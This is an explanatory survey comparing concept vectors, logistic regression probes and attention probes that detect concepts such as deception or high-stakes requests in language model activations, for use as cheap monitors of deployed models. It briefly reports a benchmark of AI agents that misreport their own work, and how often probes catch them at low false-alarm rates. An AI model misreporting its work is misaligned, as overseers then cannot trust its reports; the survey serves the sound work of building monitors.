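# Concept vectors, logistic regression probes and sequence-aware probes: which best detects concepts in language model activations

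## What a probe reads and how its accuracy is scored

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a text, and outputs a score for one concept. The concept might be whether an answer is deceptive, or whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that a bad reply could do serious harm. Training the probe does not change the model.

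Researchers use three families of probe. A concept vector is a direction computed from averages of activations, or from a similar summary. A logistic regression probe also has a direction, but an algorithm fits it to labelled examples to keep prediction errors small. A sequence-aware probe also accounts for where in the text the evidence lies, either by learning how much weight to give each word or by using the order and grouping of the words.

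The choice of probe matters most to companies that monitor deployed models. A second language model can check every conversation, but that may double the cost of the service. A probe adds little compute because it reuses activations the deployed model has already produced. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy, and Google has put misuse probes into its Gemini models. At that scale, small differences in accuracy affect many conversations. A 1% false alarm rate on a million harmless conversations produces 10,000 alarms, each of which a person or a more expensive model has to check.

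### From a text to a score

The technique began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image model. Training the probes did not change the model. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it has no false minima. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Each layer computes its features from the layer before, so the deeper layers could not have contained more information about the image. They had rearranged the information so that a flat boundary could separate the classes more accurately. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can detect a concept from one layer's features, and a concept can be present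 in a form that a linear probe misses.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one activation, a list of numbers, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, while Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Early layers tend to capture surface features and later ones more abstract properties, so researchers usually test many layers before choosing one.

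*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses high-stakes data with the 8B model. In one short text from this data, a user writes "Please help us assess the risk of the dam failing", adds that lives are at stake and asks for expert guidance. The text is 55 tokens long with its chat formatting. Bajwa and Poesio drop the formatting, which is the same in every text, and keep the 24 tokens of the message. At layer 20, which they chose for this concept, the message is a table of 24 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. The probe has 4,096 weights, w. It multiplies each number in a row by the matching weight and adds the products to get one score per token. The text's score is the average of the 24 token scores, and the probe flags the message if this average is above a chosen threshold.

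The weights come from labelled examples, here 1,500 high-stakes texts and 1,500 low-stakes ones, such as a request for help to "design a park that everyone will love". The most common concept vector, difference-in-means, is w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation for examples with the concept and μ⁻ is the average for examples without it. Logistic regression starts from a guess at w and a constant b, converts each score into a probability, and adjusts w and b to minimise the penalty for wrong probabilities. Most versions also penalise large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

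Once w exists, the two methods do the same thing with a new activation x:

score = w·x + b

Difference-in-means needs no b, so b can be set to zero. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the texts. Logistic regression often works on rescaled activations, with a mean m subtracted and the result divided by the spread s. Dividing the weights by s and absorbing the remaining constant into b gives an equivalent probe for the raw activations. Both methods therefore use the same formula, and one can't tell from it which method produced w and b. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of concept detection and model steering, accordingly scores both kinds of direction with the same dot product, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the direction of w.

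### Two design choices

Bajwa and Poesio treat a probe as two separate decisions: how to find the direction, and how to combine many tokens into one score (pooling). The three families can be classified by these two decisions, though one combination has almost no examples.

| | Fixed pooling rule | Learned pooling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from averages | Concept vector | Rarely tried |
| Direction from fitting | Logistic regression probe | Attention probe |

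The common fixed pooling rules take the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or the last token alone. An attention probe, the best-known sequence-aware design, learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token contributes to the average. Some sequence-aware probes instead use a fixed rule whose result depends on which tokens are adjacent. McKenzie and colleagues tested one that averages the scores in every window of 40 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

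A concept vector and an attention probe differ in both how they find a direction and how they pool across tokens, so a gain could come from either. In Bajwa and Poesio's results on real conversations, difference-in-means with mean pooling scored an AUROC of 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression with mean pooling scored 0.774, and the attention probe scored 0.755. Fitting the direction raised the score, and switching from mean to learned pooling lowered it. Comparing only difference-in-means with the attention probe would wrongly suggest that learned pooling helped. The two fitted probes also used different training settings, so pooling may not explain the whole drop.

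Other differences between methods can also affect a comparison. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared fitted linear probes with concept vectors on sentences from company reports and news about environmental, social and governance topics. Its concept vectors came from a recursive feature machine, a non-linear predictor that is more elaborate than averaging. The fitted probe used a second classifier to weight the layers, whereas the concept-vector method averaged over them. In ten of twelve comparisons, the two methods also put different instructions around the sentence. With the instructions held fixed on the governance topic, the probe still beat the leading concept vector in 20 of 21 cases. The instructions therefore do not explain the gap, though the treatment of layers may explain part of it.

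Pooling has a trap of its own. With a linear score, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations first and then scores the average, or scores every token and then averages the scores:

(1/n) Σ (w·xⱼ + b) = w·((1/n) Σ xⱼ) + b

The same holds for a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so an attention probe with a linear scorer can also average either before or after scoring. It does not hold for the maximum. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w is (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each number across the tokens instead gives (3, 3), an activation that neither token had, and its score is 0. Both procedures are called max pooling. Wu and colleagues take the maximum of the scores, while Hazenoot and colleagues take the maximum of the activations, so a result about one method does not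 carry over to the other.

### What each accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of texts that a probe classifies correctly at one threshold, and it depends heavily on how common the concept is. On the governance sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues included a crude baseline that counts words from a list of 16 terms. It was 74% accurate but found only 7% of the sentences that were about governance. Most of the sentences were not, so answering "no" every time would have been about as accurate. Accuracy also depends on which data are used to choose the threshold. Choosing it on the test data instead of on validation data raised the accuracy of the concept vectors by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 in the worst case, which is as large as many of the differences between methods that papers report.

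AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. In the running example, it is how often messages like the one about the dam outscore messages like the one about the park. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it because logistic regression scores centre on zero and difference-in-means scores do not, so the two methods have no common threshold for comparison. However, AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, while a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm uses only the very top.

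Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in transcripts from *AgentDecept*, their benchmark of AI agents that misreport their own work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 19% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These detection rates are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The false positive rates are for single turns of a conversation. A typical run has 16 turns, so if errors on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of clean runs.

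The detection rate at 1% false positives measures what a monitor's operator would want to know, and it can rank probes differently from AUROC. On the real conversations in Bajwa and Poesio's tests, difference-in-means with mean pooling had a clearly higher AUROC than logistic regression on the last token (0.737 against 0.686), but at 1% false positives it detected 2.3% of the high-stakes cases, while logistic regression detected 5.5%. Neither probe would be much use as a monitor that allows so few false positives. The weakness of this measure is that its threshold depends on only the few highest-scoring negatives, which would be five out of 500. Bajwa and Poesio leave the figure out for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives.

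A developer with a particular product in mind can instead fix a threshold on validation data and count both kinds of error on test data. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the probe wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positives that it misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combines these rates across several test sets into one weighted average. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed cyberattack requests 5, and false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks 2. Weights like these suit a service in which attacks are rare, but the average can hide a serious failure. One attention probe had an overall error of 3.5% but missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts.

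### When a ranking counts as consistent

Probe A can beat probe B on average across ten datasets even if B is better on four of them. A stricter test is to check whether any pair of probes reverses, meaning that A beats B in one setting, B beats A in another, and both differences are larger than the noise. A ranking is consistent if no pair reverses across the concepts and settings tested.

In Bajwa and Poesio's data, the better pooling method depends on the concept. With the difference-in-means method held fixed, the mean over tokens beat the last token for high-stakes conversations (0.737 to 0.687), but the last token won for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief (0.879 to 0.802). The 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. The better method of finding the direction can also vary between datasets. With the last token held fixed, logistic regression beat difference-in-means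 on high-stakes texts like those in training (0.968 to 0.885), but lost on role-played lies that differed from its training examples (0.554 to 0.669). This second comparison covers only two particular probes, and logistic regression did better on the same lies with mean pooling (0.706). A claim about whole families of probes has to compare either their best versions or versions that differ only in the choice being tested.

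A small difference between two scores can be due to chance. In Hazenoot and colleagues' comparison on identical sentences, the fitted probe was more accurate than the leading concept vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic. Its AUROC was lower in one of them, but only by 0.002, and the interval for that difference includes zero, so this counts as a tie and doesn't change the ranking. But only five of the twelve accuracy wins were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Intervals like this one also account only for chance in the choice of test sentences. A probe's score can depend on the random values it starts training from, and measuring that variation takes more than one training run.

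Researchers currently hold four views about which method detects concepts best. The first is that concept vectors suffice. Wu and colleagues' benchmark supports this, with difference-in-means among the best detectors across hundreds of concepts. The second is that fitted linear probes should be the default wherever labelled data exist, which Hazenoot and colleagues' results support. The third is that a probe needs to learn which tokens matter. McKenzie and colleagues' results give this modest support. They chose an attention probe because it had the highest average AUROC on their development data, but its lead over simple averaging was small. The fourth is that it is a mistake to look for one best family of methods, because Kramár and colleagues found that no single method was best under all the conditions they tested.

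## The case for concept vectors

Supporters of concept vectors argue that subtracting one average activation from another finds most of what a more elaborate method would. The calculation needs no training run and has no settings to tune, and a few dozen labelled examples can be enough. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations can also push its output towards the concept, which researchers call steering.

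The case for concept vectors depends on difference-in-means. The term also covers directions from principal components and other summaries, and some of these directions detect concepts far less accurately.

### Directions from class averages

Difference-in-means finds the direction along μ⁺ − μ⁻. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, among all unit-length directions, this one puts the greatest distance between the average scores of the two classes. The method ignores how widely the scores in each class spread around their average, which is the basis of the main objection to it.

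*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a short procedure for building a concept vector. An AI agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as a feminine and a masculine version of the same sentence. It then records the activation at the word that carries the concept and computes the difference-in-means of the 25 pairs. Topic, length and style cancel in the subtraction because both sentences in a pair share them. Without this matching, a vector for high-stakes situations built from medical emergencies and cooking questions would partly detect medicine.

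A close relative of this method compares a new activation x with each class average by cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths, and subtracts:

cos(x, μ⁺) − cos(x, μ⁻) = (x/|x|) · (μ⁺/|μ⁺| − μ⁻/|μ⁻|)

The right-hand side is again a projection onto one fixed direction, followed by a division by the length of x. If the two averages have the same length, the direction is the same as in difference-in-means, but the division can still change the order of two texts. For example, if μ⁺ = (3, 4) and μ⁻ = (4, 3), the difference is (−1, 1). Its dot product is 1 with the activation (1, 2) and 2 with (10, 12), but their cosine scores are 0.089 and 0.026. The cosine version makes sense if activations vary in length for reasons unrelated to the concept, but it discards evidence if the length depends on the concept. Wu and colleagues scored every vector with a dot product, so their benchmark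 doesn't show which version is more accurate.

### Directions from principal components and from a non-linear predictor

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Finding it requires no labels, so whether it matches the concept depends on which activations are used. Wu and colleagues computed it from only the positive examples, after subtracting their average activation. All of those texts contain the concept, so the largest remaining variation may well be in topic or style. Wu and colleagues also tested linear artificial tomography (LAT), which pairs activations at random, regardless of class, and takes the first principal component of the differences. About half of the pairs come from the same class, so their differences contain no contrast between the classes.

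Matched pairs give a much better result. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, subtracted each negative activation from that of its positive twin and took the leading eigenvector of

cov(d) + mmᵀ

where d stands for the differences and m is their average. With matched pairs, m is exactly the difference-in-means vector. If m is large compared with the variation from pair to pair, the second term dominates and the leading eigenvector points almost along m. Henry compared the two methods on 17 concepts in six models, and difference-in-means led by only 0.007 AUROC on average at the layer he preferred. The gap grew to 0.139 in the cases where the two directions disagreed most. Principal components therefore offer little here beyond an approximation to the simpler method. An eigenvector also has no preferred sign, because v and −v fit equally well. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large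 Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by correlating the scores with the labels, so even this method needs some labels in practice.

Recursive feature machines use labels much more heavily. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, build their vectors in four steps:

1. Fit a predictor f that estimates the label of a new activation from the labelled ones, giving more influence to those nearby. The influence of example z on x is exp(−√((x−z)ᵀM(x−z))/L), where L sets how fast it fades with distance. At first M is the identity matrix, so distance has its ordinary meaning.
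2. At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f, the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest.
3. Replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training set. Differences along directions that affect the prediction now count for more in the distance. Refit f and repeat for a few rounds.
4. Keep the leading eigenvectors of the final M as concept vectors.

Their detector then projects every layer's activations onto these vectors and trains a second predictor on the projections. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes a later version, published in *Science* in February 2026. For each concept, this version needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

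The more complex recursive feature machine beat logistic regression in some detection tests but not all. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers, Beaglehole and colleagues found that a recursive feature machine on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 91.6% accurate, against 92.8% for logistic regression. With all layers combined, the figures were 93.8% and 93.5%. The gap was larger when directions learned from question answering were tested on more general hallucinations. There, the recursive feature machine was 82.0% accurate on the best single layer and logistic regression 71.0%, though combining layers narrowed the gap to about two points. These tests leave out difference-in-means, so we can't tell from them whether the recursive feature machine improves on subtracting two averages. The concept vectors that lost to a fitted probe in the study by Hazenoot and colleagues also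 came from recursive feature machines.

### How few examples are enough

Building a concept vector only requires estimating averages. The random error in each coordinate of an average shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, which is why researchers often build concept vectors from very small sets. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), for example, uses 20 positive and 20 negative sentences for abstract concepts such as betrayal.

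Henry measured how reproducible such vectors are. He split 250 pairs per concept into two halves, computed a vector from each half and took the cosine between them. It averaged 0.97 across seven models from six families, but only 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The agreement roughly follows the curve

cosine = 1/(1 + c/n)

with c at about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B. By this formula, 20 pairs would give a cosine of 0.86 on GPT-2 and 0.29 on Gemma-2-2B. Reaching 0.95 would take about 63 pairs on the first model and 930 on the second. The larger figure is an extrapolation, and an independent pilot pointed to a still higher one. Henry's explanation is that in Gemma-2 the contrast between the two sentences of a pair varies along many more directions, so more of it has to average out. Twenty examples can therefore be plenty for one model and far too few for another. A developer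 can find out by splitting the available examples in half, which needs no new labels.

### AxBench: 500 concepts in four settings

The largest body of evidence for difference-in-means comes from AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. A language model wrote the positive examples. The test set also includes hard negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense.

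Wu and colleagues' description of the method takes the highest token score as the score of the whole text, although their results section mentions the mean. The linear probe in the comparison is a logistic regression probe trained on individual tokens. The AUROCs, averaged over the concepts, were:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
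| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| First principal component | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

The first two averages are almost equal, and a paired test found no significant difference between the methods. Difference-in-means scores higher in two of the four settings, ties in one and scores lower in one. In the 9B model it is 0.022 ahead at layer 20 and 0.021 behind at layer 31, so someone who had tested only one of those layers would have reported a clear winner. The overall test doesn't show whether either gap is larger than chance. Still, these results contradict the idea that a fitted probe always beats difference-in-means.

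The way a concept vector is constructed also matters a lot. Principal components score 0.29 lower than difference-in-means on average, more than ten times the gap between difference-in-means and a simple word count. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, the order of the methods barely changed, but LAT and principal components lost a lot of accuracy. A study that used LAT or principal components as its only concept vector would make concept vectors in general look weak.

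A bag-of-words classifier, which fits a logistic regression to the word counts of each text, reaches 0.914 on AxBench without using activations. Many of the benchmark's concepts concern particular words, and texts written by a language model to contain a concept tend to have a distinctive vocabulary. A vector's success on AxBench is therefore only modest evidence that it would detect something less visible in the wording, such as deception.

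The result is more impressive in one respect because Wu and colleagues had only 72 positive texts per concept and used Gemma-2-2B, the model on which Henry's vectors were least reproducible. A vector can apparently rank texts accurately even when it is trained on too few texts to be reproducible. Two differences in setup may have helped. Wu and colleagues averaged over every token of a text, while Henry used one token per sentence. Their negative training texts were also ordinary answers to unrelated requests, which differ greatly from the positive texts.

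AxBench also tests steering. Wu and colleagues added each vector to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 and the probe's direction scored 0.098, even though the two detect concepts equally well. Both scored far below asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. Difference-in-means doesn't always steer better than a probe's direction. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, directions from linear and logistic regression worked better than difference-in-means, and recursive feature machines worked best.

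### When the averages point the wrong way

Difference-in-means can lose a lot of accuracy if activations vary within each class in a structured way. Suppose a probe reads two features. The first responds to both high stakes and an urgent tone, and the second responds only to tone. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The class averages differ by 1 on the first feature and are equal on the second.

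Difference-in-means is then (1, 0), so the probe ignores the second feature. The distance between the average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class, is d′ = 1/1 = 1. If the scores in both classes follow a normal distribution with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(0.71), or about 0.76.

The direction (1, −0.8) subtracts most of the tone, which removes much of the noise in the first feature. The averages are still 1 apart, because tone doesn't differ between the classes. But the variance within each class falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and d′ is 1.67. The AUROC rises to about 0.88, and no other linear direction does better.

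Linear discriminant analysis finds this direction in general. It multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (2.78, −2.22), which points the same way as (1, −0.8). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an early study of how language models represent true and false statements, explains the formula in terms of whitening, which multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2) so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Difference-in-means on the whitened activations gives the same scores as the formula above.

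Whitening also corrects for unequal spread. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two independent features, but one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. Difference-in-means weights them equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.56. Whitening gives the noisier feature almost no weight and reaches 0.76. If all features are uncorrelated and equally spread, whitening makes no difference.

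Real activations often resemble the harder cases. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Difference-in-means scored between 0.60 and 0.89, while a partly whitened direction from the same examples scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Henry found a smaller and less consistent gap across 102 combinations of concept and model. Difference-in-means averaged 0.965 and the whitened version 0.997, but the median gap was only 0.008. Whitening added almost nothing in the 54 cases where difference-in-means already reached 0.99, but added 0.117 in the 22 cases where it fell below 0.95. Those failures were concentrated in a few concepts, including deception, threat severity and authorization. Henry used sentence pairs designed to differ in one concept, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's Yelp reviews and answers to trivia-like questions differ in many ways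 at once, which probably leaves more irrelevant variation for whitening to remove.

Research on hallucination detection partly supports both advocates and critics of concept vectors. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that detection in three models of about 7 billion parameters depended on a single direction, the shift between the class averages. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Yet a one-dimensional classifier performed worse than one that used the full activations, and a whitened direction closed about 73% of that gap.

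### What whitening costs

Whitening can answer the objection, and the result is still a concept vector because it is computed from averages and covariances. But the method loses much of its simplicity. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With one averaged activation for each of the 3,000 training texts in the running example, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and the formula can't be used without modification.

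The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

With a very large λ, partial whitening reduces to difference-in-means, and with a small one it is nearly full whitening. In the two-feature example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and an AUROC of 0.84, which achieves more than half of the possible gain. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions and got their best detection with λ near the average variance of a coordinate. Henry also had few examples, with only 400 training texts per concept. So partial whitening can work with modest data. It adds a setting to choose, but standard formulas can set it from the data.

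Faint signals need far more examples. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained probes to tell whether the word was right. On Llama-3.2-3B, a fully whitened direction reached an AUROC of 0.557 with 20,000 examples and 0.610 with 1.22 million. The same increase in examples raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B by 0.033. More examples help because inverting Σ magnifies the errors in its estimate. Even if every true variance were 1, the variances estimated from 20,000 examples would range from about 0.37 to 1.94 for activations of this size, and the inverse exaggerates the directions whose variance came out too low. Bhandari and colleagues didn't try partial whitening on the smaller sample, so some of the loss may have been avoidable. Estimating the correlations was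 still worthwhile. On validation data, full whitening scored between 0.61 and 0.77, while a version that corrected for unequal spread but ignored correlations scored between 0.52 and 0.65.

Whitening also relies on the correlations holding on new texts. If the two features in the example stop being correlated, subtracting the tone adds noise instead of removing it. The AUROC of (1, −0.8) then drops to 0.71, while difference-in-means stays at 0.76. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the whitened version only on test statements from the same distribution as the training statements. Bhandari and colleagues compared the two methods on two new question sets. With Qwen2.5-3B, difference-in-means beat whitening on both sets, by as much as 0.672 to 0.595, but it lost on both with the other two models.

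Finally, whitening can make a direction worse for steering. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation would raise the first feature but also make the tone less urgent, although the two classes don't differ in tone. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the partly whitened direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of difference-in-means. For sentiment, a similar direction had only 22% to 54% of the effect when they used the same texts for detection and steering, although the best detector had seemed to steer about as well in an earlier comparison that didn't use the same texts. A developer who wants both an accurate detector and a strong steering vector will usually do better to compute a separate vector for each.

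## The case for logistic regression probes

Whitening corrects a direction using an estimate of how every pair of coordinates varies together. Logistic regression makes a similar correction without this estimate, by finding the weights that best predict the training labels. Its supporters point out that this search is fast and has only one solution, and that far more complex classifiers rarely detect concepts much more accurately.

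### How the fit weighs examples

Give each training text a label y, which is 1 if the text contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't. The margin of a text is m = y(w·x + b). It is positive when the probe puts the text on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)|w|²

The first term is the logistic loss. A text on the boundary adds 0.69 to the sum, one with a margin of 3 adds 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 adds 3.05. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength.

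Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows what the solution looks like:

w = (1/λn) Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ))

The fitted direction is therefore also a difference between positive and negative examples, but the examples have unequal weights. A text on the boundary has a weight of 0.5, a text with a margin of 3 has 0.05, and a text with a margin of −3 has 0.95. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference-in-means depends only on the centres of the two classes.

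Suppose a training set has equally many high-stakes and harmless texts, and the activations have two features. The first is 1 in high-stakes texts and −1 in harmless ones. The second responds to engineering, and is 20 in a tenth of the high-stakes texts and 0 in all the others. Difference-in-means is (2, 2), which gives both features equal weight. A harmless engineering question with activation (−1, 20) therefore scores 38, while an ordinary high-stakes text, (1, 0), scores 2. Logistic regression with λ = 0.01 gives weights of about (3.3, 0.16), because the engineering texts are so far on the correct side of the decision boundary that they hardly affect the fit. With these weights, the harmless question scores about −0.1 and the high-stakes text 3.3.

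The same weighting discounts variation unrelated to the concept. In the earlier example of stakes and tone, harmless texts with an urgent tone tend to land on the wrong side of the boundary, so they get heavy weights and push the coefficient on tone below zero. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and full whitening have the same ideal direction. With enough data, logistic regression would therefore find (1, −0.8) in that example without computing a covariance matrix.

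The penalty strength λ controls how far the fit departs from simple averaging. As λ grows, the margins depend less on the texts, so the weights within each class become equal and w points along the difference-in-means direction. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, then as λ approaches zero the direction depends on only the few examples closest to the boundary. This focus makes the fit sensitive to wrong labels, because a mislabelled text usually has a negative margin and so gets close to the maximum weight.

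### Tuning the penalty

Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a flat boundary can often separate a training set perfectly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2026) found such a boundary in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. When the boundary is perfect, doubling w and b doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. A penalty with any λ above zero gives the problem exactly one solution. Fits that use the same activations, labels and λ will therefore produce the same probe from any starting values, as long as they are run to the end.

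RAPTOR is a procedure for choosing λ. At each layer, it rescales the last-token activations and tries 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n. It keeps the value with the highest accuracy on validation texts, then refits the probe on both the training and validation texts. Gao and colleagues tested it on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on six datasets written by people. The datasets cover film-review sentiment, hate speech, sarcastic headlines, claims about cities, common-knowledge claims, and factual statements from the CounterFact dataset.

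Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with four other methods: difference-in-means, with the threshold halfway between the class averages; logistic regression with λ fixed at 1/n; Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which represents a concept as a distribution over directions; and xRFM, a newer implementation of the recursive feature machine. The accuracies below are averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, with five random splits of each dataset. They measured stability in 18 of the combinations, as the typical cosine between directions from repeated fits that each left out a random 20% of the examples.

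| Method | Accuracy at best layer (%) | Accuracy averaged over layers (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned λ (RAPTOR) | 86.6 | 81.9 | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4 | 81.9 | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9 | 78.5 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, fixed λ | 83.6 | 78.3 | 0.81 |
| Difference-in-means | 82.7 | 74.7 | 0.99 |

At the best layer, the tuned probe was more accurate than difference-in-means in 34 of the 36 combinations. The two exceptions were on claims about cities, where both methods were about 99% accurate. On AxBench, by contrast, the two methods nearly tied. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, since logistic regression fits b to the data and the midpoint rule does not. AxBench avoided this problem by reporting AUROC, which Gao and colleagues don't.

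Most of logistic regression's gain over difference-in-means at the best layer came from tuning the penalty λ. With λ fixed at 1/n, logistic regression was only 0.9 percentage points ahead, and tuning added another 3.1. On common-knowledge claims, difference-in-means beat the fixed-penalty probe in all six models. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is 1/n, so a researcher who doesn't change it could easily conclude that logistic regression is hardly better than difference-in-means.

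The tie with xRFM is good evidence that a linear probe loses little by being simple. xRFM is a non-linear predictor and took longer to train in every combination. The tuned probe's small lead at the best layer came entirely from CounterFact, where it was 1.94 points ahead. That dataset contains several statements about the same subject, and random splits put some in the training set and others in the test set. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject together, the lead fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. A likely reason for the original lead is that xRFM gives more influence to nearby examples, so a false statement in the training set could cause it to misclassify a true one on the same subject. The tuned probe still beat GCS by 2.7 points on the regrouped data.

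Stability and accuracy did not go together. Difference-in-means was the most stable method and the least accurate. Gao and colleagues explain stability by splitting a fitted direction into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which is noise. For two probes fitted to independent samples, the cosine is roughly

α²/(α² + σ²)

A cosine of 0.90 would mean the noise is a third as long as the signal. The real noise is probably larger, because any two of the repeated fits shared most of their examples. The comparison with xRFM is also rough, since only its directions were in rescaled coordinates. The two logistic probes are directly comparable, and the tuned one was more accurate and more stable.

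### Sentences from company reports

Hazenoot and colleagues compared a fitted probe with a wider range of alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of the environmental, social and governance topics. Between 27% and 40% of the sentences were positive. For each topic, the researchers used 1,000 sentences for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

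Their probe trains a ridge classifier at each layer to predict the label by minimising squared error plus an L2 penalty, then combines the scores from all layers with a logistic regression. For two classes, the ridge classifier's direction differs from the partly whitened direction only in length. Each layer's classifier could therefore also count as a concept vector, computed on rescaled activations. The study is good evidence for correcting a direction for correlated features and for learning which layers matter. It is weaker evidence for the logistic loss, which is used only to combine the layers' scores.

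For the probe, Hazenoot and colleagues tried the last token, the mean and the maximum, and kept whichever was most accurate on the validation sentences. This was the last token for the environmental topic in all four models, and the maximum for the other two topics in most models. The concept vectors always used the last token. This difference doesn't explain why the probe did better, because it also did better in nearly all the governance comparisons with matched instructions, where both methods used the last token.

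The first three rows below are averages over the four models on the 500 test sentences. The other three rows use different models or word counts. The results for embeddings and word counts come from cross-validation, and those for the fine-tuned classifiers are published results.

| Method | Environmental (%) | Social (%) | Governance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted probe | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Leading concept vector | 91.5 | 84.8 | 82.1 |
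| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 90.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
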